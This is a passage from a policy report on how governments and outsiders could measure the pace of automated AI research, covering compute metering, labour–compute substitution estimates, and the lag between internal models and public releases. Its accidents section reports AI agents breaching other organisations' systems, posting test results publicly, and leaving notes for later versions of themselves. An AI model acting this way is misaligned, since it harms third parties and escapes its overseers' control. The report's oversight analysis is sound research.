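Network traffic is less promising for this purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that traffic inside a server may not distinguish training from inference, because both spread their work over many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers devices that would copy samples of the traffic. Installing these between chips would be very difficult. Installing them between servers would be easier but might reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster,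 so that an operator could later show that its declared jobs account for the traffic, but the design is so far only schematic.

### An agent's experiment and a person's

Even if one of these classifiers worked perfectly, it couldn't show whether a person or an agent was doing the research. In the earlier example of a research cycle, a team trained two small models, one with extra worked solutions and one without. Either a person or an agent could have written the code and started both runs. If the code is the same, the chips do the same calculations, with the same power draw and network traffic.

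The agent's own reasoning also takes compute, but a classifier would label it as inference, along with answers to customers. A laboratory where agents do all the research would therefore show a mixture of inference and mostly small training runs, as would one where people do the research and customers use the chatbot. Reinforcement learning makes the labels even less useful because it alternates between inference and training.

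A change in the mix of jobs might be a clue to automated research. If a developer started running ten times as many small experiments without hiring anyone, outsiders could reasonably suspect that agents were running them. But outsiders would need to count the experiments, and a total for the site doesn't show how many there were. The increase could also have come from buying more chips or moving to a research programme with smaller experiments. The best evidence would be a record of which account started each job and what the agent did beforehand, and the developer has those records.

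### Thresholds on a single training run

Governments have mostly avoided these problems by asking developers about large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari explain that a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report any run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to Ansari, both rules depend on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

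At 40% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s would need about 15 days to reach the American threshold. An experiment that uses 1,000 H100s for a week is much smaller:

1,000 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

This is about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one. If the developer in the earlier example used its 10,000 chips to run ten such experiments at a time, it would perform 10^26 operations in about 21 weeks. By then it would have finished more than 200 experiments, none of which it would have to report. An agent's own thinking is inference, so a threshold on training generally doesn't cover it.

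Thresholds like these make sense for finding the most capable models, since training compute is a rough proxy for capability and a small experiment rarely produces a dangerous model. They are much less useful for measuring the pace of research. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, which suggests that a large share of research compute could go unreported.

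The American order also covered cloud providers with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. Such a rule applies whatever the chips are doing, but reporting a cluster's size again reveals only its capacity.

### Monitoring on the chips

Some researchers want chips to measure how much computing they do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that would count clock cycles or other signs of activity, so that a regulator could add up the compute a job had used. Ansari reviews three designs. In one, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each track an allowance that runs down as the chip works. In another, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance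 counters that H100s already have, but engineers designed those for debugging, not as evidence for a regulator.

Ansari considers billing records and coarse power monitoring ready to use now, as well as workload classification where the operator cooperates. On-chip metering still needs research. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If they had started in April 2026, when he wrote, the meters would be in widespread use between late 2031 and early 2034.

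Meters could make reports of large training runs much easier to check, but they would count an agent's experiments and a person's in the same total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* also discusses confidential computing, which lets a customer prove certain facts about a job without revealing its code or data. A developer might one day use this to prove which program ran, but it would also have to supply trustworthy records from its own software to show whether an agent started the program.

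## How far a fixed stock of computers limits the work inside

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a developer has, even though they can't see what the chips are doing. A government could still learn a lot from that estimate if the number of chips capped how much research progress the developer could make. Researchers disagree about whether there is such a cap and how high it is.

### Labour and compute

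Research needs labour from people or agents, and compute for experiments. In the earlier example of a team comparing two small models, a thousand more agents couldn't have settled the question before the runs finished. But they might have caught a bug that would have wasted a run, or noticed after a day that the comparison was hopeless and stopped it. Labour can therefore replace some compute, and the debate is about how much.

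Economists usually describe such a trade-off with a production function, a formula that converts inputs into output. The standard one here is:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is research output. Some writers read it directly as the pace of software progress.
- L is labour, the combined work of people and agents.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of labour relative to compute.
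- ρ (rho) is a number no greater than 1 that sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), carries the same information as ρ but is easier to interpret. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to staff, a developer minimising its costs will raise its ratio of chips to staff by about σ%. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

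Suppose a = 0.5 and L and K both start at 1, so Y also starts at 1. Agents then add labour while K stays fixed. If σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5). Ten times the labour gives 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As L grows, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 2 but never reaches it. If σ = 0.8, ρ is −0.25, and the same steps give about 2.7 for ten times the labour and a ceiling of 16.

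| σ | 10x labour | 100x labour | 1,000x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 5.3x | 8.3x | 16x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x | 330x | no ceiling |

Every row describes the same visible cluster. Even if a government counted every chip correctly and knew that agents had multiplied the labour a hundredfold, it could not tell whether research was going at its old pace or 35 times faster.

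The ceiling also depends on a. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a developer minimises its costs, an input's share of spending shows how strongly output responds to that input. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. If a is 1/3 instead of 0.5, the ceiling falls from 2x to 1.5x when σ is 0.5, and from 16x to about 5x when σ is 0.8.

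The gain also depends on where the agents' chips come from. In the earlier example, the developer took them from serving customers, which leaves K unchanged. If it took them from its own experiments, K would fall. With σ = 0.5, a developer that multiplied its labour by ten but gave up half its experimental compute would do 0.95 times as much research as before. With σ = 0.8, it would do only 1.7 times as much.

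### Attempts to estimate σ

Epoch AI has used a σ of 0.7, which comes from one study of American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, if this figure held for AI research, no number of agents, however clever, could speed up software progress more than about sixfold without more compute. Estimates from the wider economy put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87 (ρ between −1.2 and −0.15), which gives ceilings from roughly twofold to a hundredfold.

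Forethought gives several reasons not to rely on these figures. The ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies by only about a factor of two, while automation could raise it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of workers who are cleverer or think faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster.

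Long-run studies also tend to find higher values of σ than short-run ones. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Forethought thinks fast agents might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, so the long-run value would apply almost at once. This is possible, but some of the reorganisation would require experiments, which take time.

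Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of staff, average wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. They then measured how strongly compute per employee rose as chips became cheaper relative to staff, which is σ as defined above.

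The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Chips had become much cheaper relative to wages, and developers had responded by buying far more compute per employee. On this estimate, labour can readily replace compute, so a fixed cluster sets no upper limit on research.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn about them. The number of experiments a developer can run at close to full scale would then matter, rather than its raw compute. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive over the period, even though each calculation became cheaper. When the regression accounted for the size of training runs, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and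 a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The results depend far more on the choice of assumption than on the choice of data. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but that slightly overstates how close the 0.89 in the last row is to the others. A σ of 0.89 does imply a ceiling, since it is below 1, but with a = 0.5 that ceiling would be above 300x.

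The weakest part of the data is the compute used for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost a third as much as its training compute, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in the same year, which attributes only about a tenth of research compute to final training runs, though the two figures may not cover the same things. An error in the ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed, the assumption could distort both results. The near-frontier estimate is affected most, because the number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, which the assumption fixes at the same value every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

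These results leave σ anywhere between 0 and well above 1, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which assumption is right. They show that if σ is below 1, software alone can produce an intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and do so fast enough that human researchers could have started an explosion without any agents. They find this condition implausible.

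### Whether experiments have to be large

Much of the disagreement over σ is about how large an experiment has to be. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The Anthropic project described earlier ran into a version of this problem.

Suppose a developer's largest training run occupies 100,000 chips for 100 days, and researchers trust only experiments at least 1% of that size. Each experiment then takes at least 1,000 chips for 100 days, so the whole cluster can run at most 100 of them in that time, however many people or agents are waiting for results. More efficient software doesn't raise this limit, because the developer will use the same gains to make its largest run more capable, and experiments will still need at least 1% of that run's computing power.

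Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others, which found that better algorithms for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) made small runs about 1.5 times more efficient each year, and frontier runs 2.5 times more efficient. Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on growing compute.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more chips. If this formula held, agents on an existing cluster might make large improvements to the algorithms and get little benefit from them.

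Forethought replies that agents may not need near-frontier experiments. They could extrapolate from smaller experiments, design them better and stop more of them early. And when software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. K in the formula would then stand for the number of experiments, which can grow while the number of chips stays the same. With σ = 0.5, ten times the labour multiplies output by 1.8 if K is fixed, but by 4.6 if each experiment needs a third as much compute. If labour and experiments both increase tenfold, output increases tenfold whatever σ is.

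Forethought also argues from history that a lack of near-frontier experiments has not held back algorithms. Over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size. Algorithmic progress has not slowed, though it should have if such experiments were the bottleneck.

This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is weak. Developers were also hiring quickly over those years, with staff at the leading companies recently growing two- or threefold a year. The extra researchers could have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments. Gundlach's finding suggests another explanation, that the larger runs themselves made the new algorithms more valuable.

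That finding is ambiguous too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A developer with a fixed cluster would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has yet set thousands of capable agents to work on that problem for long enough to learn how much improvement is possible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could test for the bottleneck by randomly varying each team's labour and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers what they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

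Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. It concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion early on, because values in this range give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Those predictions can still differ by a factor of three. With a thousand times the labour, the formula gives about 10x if ρ is −0.2 and 32x if ρ is 0. Forethought puts the chance of a very large software explosion, in which effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, at 10–40%.

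### Returns to research effort

The formula gives the output of a certain amount of labour and compute at one moment. But research also improves the agents that do it and uses up the easier ideas. Researchers compare these two effects using the returns to research, usually written r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort so far. If agents do all the research and nothing else holds them back, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and gradually slows when it is below 1.

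*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21) for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). The most important values are above 1, but not by enough to be confident.

The need for compute to run experiments could raise the threshold for an explosion considerably. If σ is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition becomes r × a > 1, where a is labour's weight. With a = 1/3, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any of these central estimates. With a = 0.5, it would have to exceed 2. The threshold falls back towards 1 if better software also multiplies the number of useful experiments, so it depends again on whether small experiments are enough.

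Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, objects to treating labour as a single quantity. The usual models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If agents come to need less compute but can't learn the remaining tasks, the research will have to wait for people to do them. If agents learn every task but still need as much compute for each one, the same chips will be spread over more work.

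Tadepalli estimates the first of these from METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete and from the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite. On his assumptions, each doubling of the length that models can complete automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, which vary all his inputs to reflect their uncertainty. The main uncertainty is how quickly efficiency is improving. He warns against reading 49% as a probability. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the figure isn't evidence against the bottleneck.

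Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through Epoch AI's capability index. Their central calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The effort put into AI research and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year. One doubling of effort has therefore bought about one doubling of efficiency.
2. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score on the index by about 4.5 points.
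3. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again. That requires each point to add at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has actually added to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain and perhaps zero. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham's team thinks this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points would mean that productivity rose by only about 9% with each point.

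Labour is also only one input. With a = 0.5 and σ = 0.8 in the production function, a fourfold increase in labour raises research output 1.9x, or about 4% a point. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added more than 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short METR note on the longer paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calculation "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

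One experiment suggests that current agents can run out of useful things to do before they run out of chips. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that contributors compete to train as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, METR tested six AI models, which started from a version that people had already highly optimised and could spend up to $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but that the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained.

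*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the lower ones. If that is right, ten times as many agents supply much less than ten times the labour, and L in the formula may be growing more slowly than the agents' token counts. The comparison applies to current models, though, and a better model may be able to do harder tasks.

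GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) argues that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The paper's conclusion is more worrying than Cunningham and colleagues' result but compatible with it, because their result concerns the recent past.

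### What construction tells a government

A government can use a count of chips to work out the most operations a cluster can perform in a year, and the cluster's owner can't secretly carry out a training run that needs ten times as many. But developers keep achieving more with each operation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, and the cost of running one about tenfold. A cluster that looks unchanged after a year might therefore train models as if it were three times as large. If agents speed up the search for better algorithms, these gains will come faster, and outsiders won't see the change.

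Construction also gives warning of large expansions. At Abilene, outsiders could see land clearing a year before the first building looked nearly finished. How useful this warning is depends on the unsettled question of whether progress requires large experiments or small ones are enough. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a feedback loop inside the laboratory, where better models find better algorithms, from one that runs through the economy, where better models earn money that pays for more chips. If large experiments are the bottleneck, a developer can't go much faster for long without the second loop, which is slower and involves construction that outsiders can see. Satellite images would then be a fairly good guide to the next few years. If small experiments are enough, the first loop can produce a lot of progress before any new construction begins.

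A count of chips is a poor guide to the rate of research within a single year. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and in the production function an error of that size in K changes output by at most 1.4x. Not knowing σ creates much more uncertainty, which better satellite images can't reduce. The possible outcomes in the table range from no change to 4.6x with ten times the labour, and from no change to 35x with a hundred times.

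The rate of progress could also rise and fall between one expansion and the next. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because agents will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. Amdahl's law then limits the gain: if a training method has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, cutting one step's compute to almost nothing can't quite double the efficiency of the whole. A developer might speed up for a few months and then slow down, with the same buildings and much the same electricity bill throughout.

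Outsiders would learn more from knowing how a developer divides its compute between experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what developers spend on inference for research. They did find a July 2026 product announcement in which OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. No permit or satellite image would have revealed this change, and outsiders know about it only because OpenAI mentioned it.

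## What releases, leaks and accidents have revealed

Chips and buildings reveal little about the pace of research, so outsiders depend on a developer's released models, its people's statements and its accidents. Premise 3 of the argument was that gains from automated research need not appear in products, and premise 4 was that insiders need not tell anyone. Both are easy to accept as possibilities, and the record of 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of what happens in practice.

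### From internal use to release

Developers normally use a new model internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Exact dates are scarce. Even for well-known models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says only that staff appear to have used them before release.

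Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic states in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems, a precaution it had not taken with any earlier model. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (R&D World, *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*), but let only a small number of partners use it, for cyber defence. On 9 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026), it launched two models of the same class with new safeguards. Staff had therefore been using a model of this class for 42 days before the announcement and 105 days before the wider launch.

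For earlier models, the best source is *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research. The table also includes two OpenAI models that had no release date when outsiders first heard of them. One performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition, and AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that its release was still months away. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the other, a model for long-running tasks.

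| Model | Inside the developer | Outside | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining finished around August 2022 | Released March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Existed as "Q*" by November 2023 | Released September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| OpenAI's competition mathematics model | Existed by August 2025 | Release still months away | Months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use from 24 February 2026 | Announced 7 April, wider launch of its class 9 June | 42 days, 105 days |
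| OpenAI's long-running model | Announced around May 2026 | Still internal on 20 July | At least 2 months |

These intervals don't all measure the same thing. GPT-4's starts at the end of pretraining, while Mythos's starts at the first internal use of an early version, which was probably less polished than the models launched in June.

Buck and Anders estimate that working inside a leading developer is currently about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They are comparing insiders with a well-connected researcher who already hears rumours, so most of the public is further behind. They think competition has shortened the gap since GPT-4, because a developer that holds back its best model now risks losing customers to a rival. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year and that no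 model since has led for as long.

A fixed delay before release postpones the evidence of faster research but does not hide it. If research doubles in speed and each model still comes out 105 days after staff get it, products will start improving twice as fast 105 days later. To keep products improving at the old rate, the developer would have to lengthen the delay by half a month every month. After a year, its products would be six months further behind its internal models. Outsiders could notice this if they knew when staff began using each model, as they do for Mythos Preview.

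The same delay also conceals more progress when research is faster. Amodei estimated that people at a single laboratory achieve a fourfold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, 105 days of research produces a gain of about 1.5x. If research went twice as fast, the same 105 days would produce a gain of 2.2x.

Even when a gain reaches a product, its cause may be unclear. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend, but attributes this to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Outsiders could test the model to confirm the improvement but could not check the explanation.

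A withheld model can leave public traces if people outside the developer use it. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to look for such flaws before the wider launch. Outsiders knew to consider Mythos as an explanation because Anthropic had announced the model and its purpose. If Anthropic's staff had used it only to build its successor, there would have been no such rise in disclosures.

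### Reasons to withhold and reasons to sell

The gap may since have widened. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

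The many sources are anonymous, and alarmed employees have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is also not a measurement. Mills does cite some public evidence, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Results like this suggest that the internal models are strong, but they don't show how quickly the next ones will arrive.

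Neither company disputed the gap in its statement to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. If either company stopped releasing its best models, premise 3 would describe its normal practice.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public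 release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or government intervention.

The interviewees gave these reasons most often:

| Reason to withhold | Interviews | Reason to release | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors could use the model to catch up | 12 | Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Serving customers uses chips that research needs | 10 | Governments might intervene | 7 |
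| Others might copy or misuse the model | 6 | Some companies value openness or depend on sales | 6 |

One interviewee, a former researcher at a leading developer, guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A developer that believed this would be reluctant to sell the compute to anyone else. A startup founder replied, in effect, that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and that investors want to see revenue grow.

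The sample is small and not random, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the size of the majority. The researchers invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found through personal recommendations. They used Claude to group the answers about release. Interviewees generally used "internal" to mean hidden from the public and customers, though not necessarily from governments.

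A shortage of chips may already be affecting releases. R&D World suggests that the shortage contributed to Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, although Anthropic said the reason was the danger of cyberattacks. In March 2026 OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, and said it needed the chips for coding and business customers and for an unreleased model.

Revenue gives developers a strong reason to release something, but not necessarily their best model. Another person interviewed by Field and colleagues expected developers to train a large model, keep it in-house, and use its output to train cheaper ones for sale. Mills reports a similar idea, in which customers would get products for business, science or mathematics while the most capable systems stayed inside the company. Buck and Anders add that outsiders learn less about a model from finished applications than from direct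 access to it.

Competition also doesn't always push developers to release their best models. A developer needs a product at least as good as its rivals', and one with a large lead can meet that standard with an old model. Buck and Anders expect the gap between internal and public models to grow in this situation, especially if the lead came from automated research. Products would then reveal least about the internal models of the developer that had accelerated most.

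Developers gain more prestige from announcing models than from releasing them. OpenAI's long-running model made headlines for its mathematics in May 2026 while the public still had no access to it. Such announcements can also help with hiring, and AI Frontiers notes that strict security might put off researchers used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Developers therefore have good reasons to reveal that an impressive model exists, but much less reason to publish how many agents are working on its successor or how much time those agents save.

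### What insiders have said

Many insiders spoke publicly in 2026, which is consistent with Premise 4 because the premise requires only that insiders *can* stay silent. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories included company leaders such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

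The statement gives no rate of progress and describes automation's effect on that rate as hard to predict. Some signatories went a little further in personal comments. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who has tested AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace "a shock". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that at the current pace new models would significantly raise the stakes every couple of weeks. Such comments are good evidence that people inside the companies find progress fast, but we can't tell from them whether research has sped up by 1.5x or 3x.

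Former employees also speak publicly. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared accidents during internal use to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. But people who resign lose access to new information. If inside access gives about 2.5 months of foresight, someone who left a year ago may know little about current models that an attentive outsider doesn't. Their knowledge of how managers respond to warnings probably stays useful for longer.

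Current employees don't know everything either. Buck and Anders say that developers keep some projects secret from their own staff, and that employees often have to rely on rumour for news of other companies. They guess that a technical employee still knows enough to close more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive. An engineer might know that agents have transformed their own team's work but not whether the next model will arrive sooner.

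The press has obtained some details that developers had not announced. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes apparently meant for later versions of itself. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. The leak gives an indication of how many models a developer may have that the public never sees, but it doesn't show whether people or AI did the research.

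Employees might give outsiders better information if speaking carried less risk. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* called for "much stronger whistleblower protections", so that the public could be more confident that developers were following their own safety policies. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said after the Axios report that Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees. But whistleblower rules usually concern danger or broken rules, so an employee who knew only that research was going three times as fast might have no violation to report.

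### What accidents have shown

Outsiders have learned more specific information from accidents than from warnings, including dates and sometimes model names. The table lists four incidents from 2026. The dates for the GitHub case are based on Transformer's finding that OpenAI disclosed it at least ten weeks after it happened. The dates for the Anthropic cases come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

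| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned | Who found or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased OpenAI model posted test results to GitHub | By about 11 May | 20 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An incident involving the Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | The government received notice after 84 days |
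| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, with OpenAI making the connection on 20 July |

Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack within three days of its end because the victim noticed it. In the other cases, it took them at least ten weeks to find out. Four incidents are too few to establish a rule, and an attack on a company's servers is easier to notice than a stray post. But although the GitHub post was public, outsiders learned its significance only when OpenAI explained it.

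Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it published its account. OpenAI didn't know either. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected it. Four days later, OpenAI realised that this was the incident it had been investigating internally, and on 21 July it publicly named its models. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI's staff had not made the connection that outsiders needed, although Premise 4 assumes that someone inside knows what is going on.

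Outsiders may learn much more once an accident is public. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's own report traced the agents' behaviour back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Outsiders therefore have mainly OpenAI's account of most of the period in which the behaviour developed.

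OpenAI said it had paused internal access to the long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure, then restored limited access with better monitoring. Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee who praised the company for doing this "at expense to internal acceleration", so at least one person there thought the model was speeding up the company's work. Outsiders would probably not have learned this without the failures, and they still don't know how large the effect was.

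Developers have learned from accidents too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

All these incidents became known because something crossed into another party's systems, because the developer chose to disclose it, or both. This includes the German wiki page that OpenAI's agents apparently took over, which came to light even though the company had not reported it. But agents that speed up research can write code, run experiments and train a better model entirely on computers the developer controls, so outsiders would have no damaged server to investigate.

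*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a similar problem for regulators. A regulator that could demand a developer's code and data would still have to know which company to investigate, and purely internal systems "generate no signals" that would help. This is slightly too strong, because a developer that gives more work to more agents will probably have more accidents, and a sudden rise might be a clue. But the number of reported accidents also depends on the agents' permissions, the developer's safeguards and its willingness to report problems. A developer with careful safeguards and well-behaved agents could have very few accidents even if its research was moving fast.

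## What developers and outside evaluators have measured from inside

Measuring the rate of research takes internal data, because accidents and press reports don't reveal it. The figures therefore come from a developer's own staff or from outside evaluators the developer has let in. Most of the staff's figures describe how much of the work AI does rather than how fast the models improve.

### What developers count

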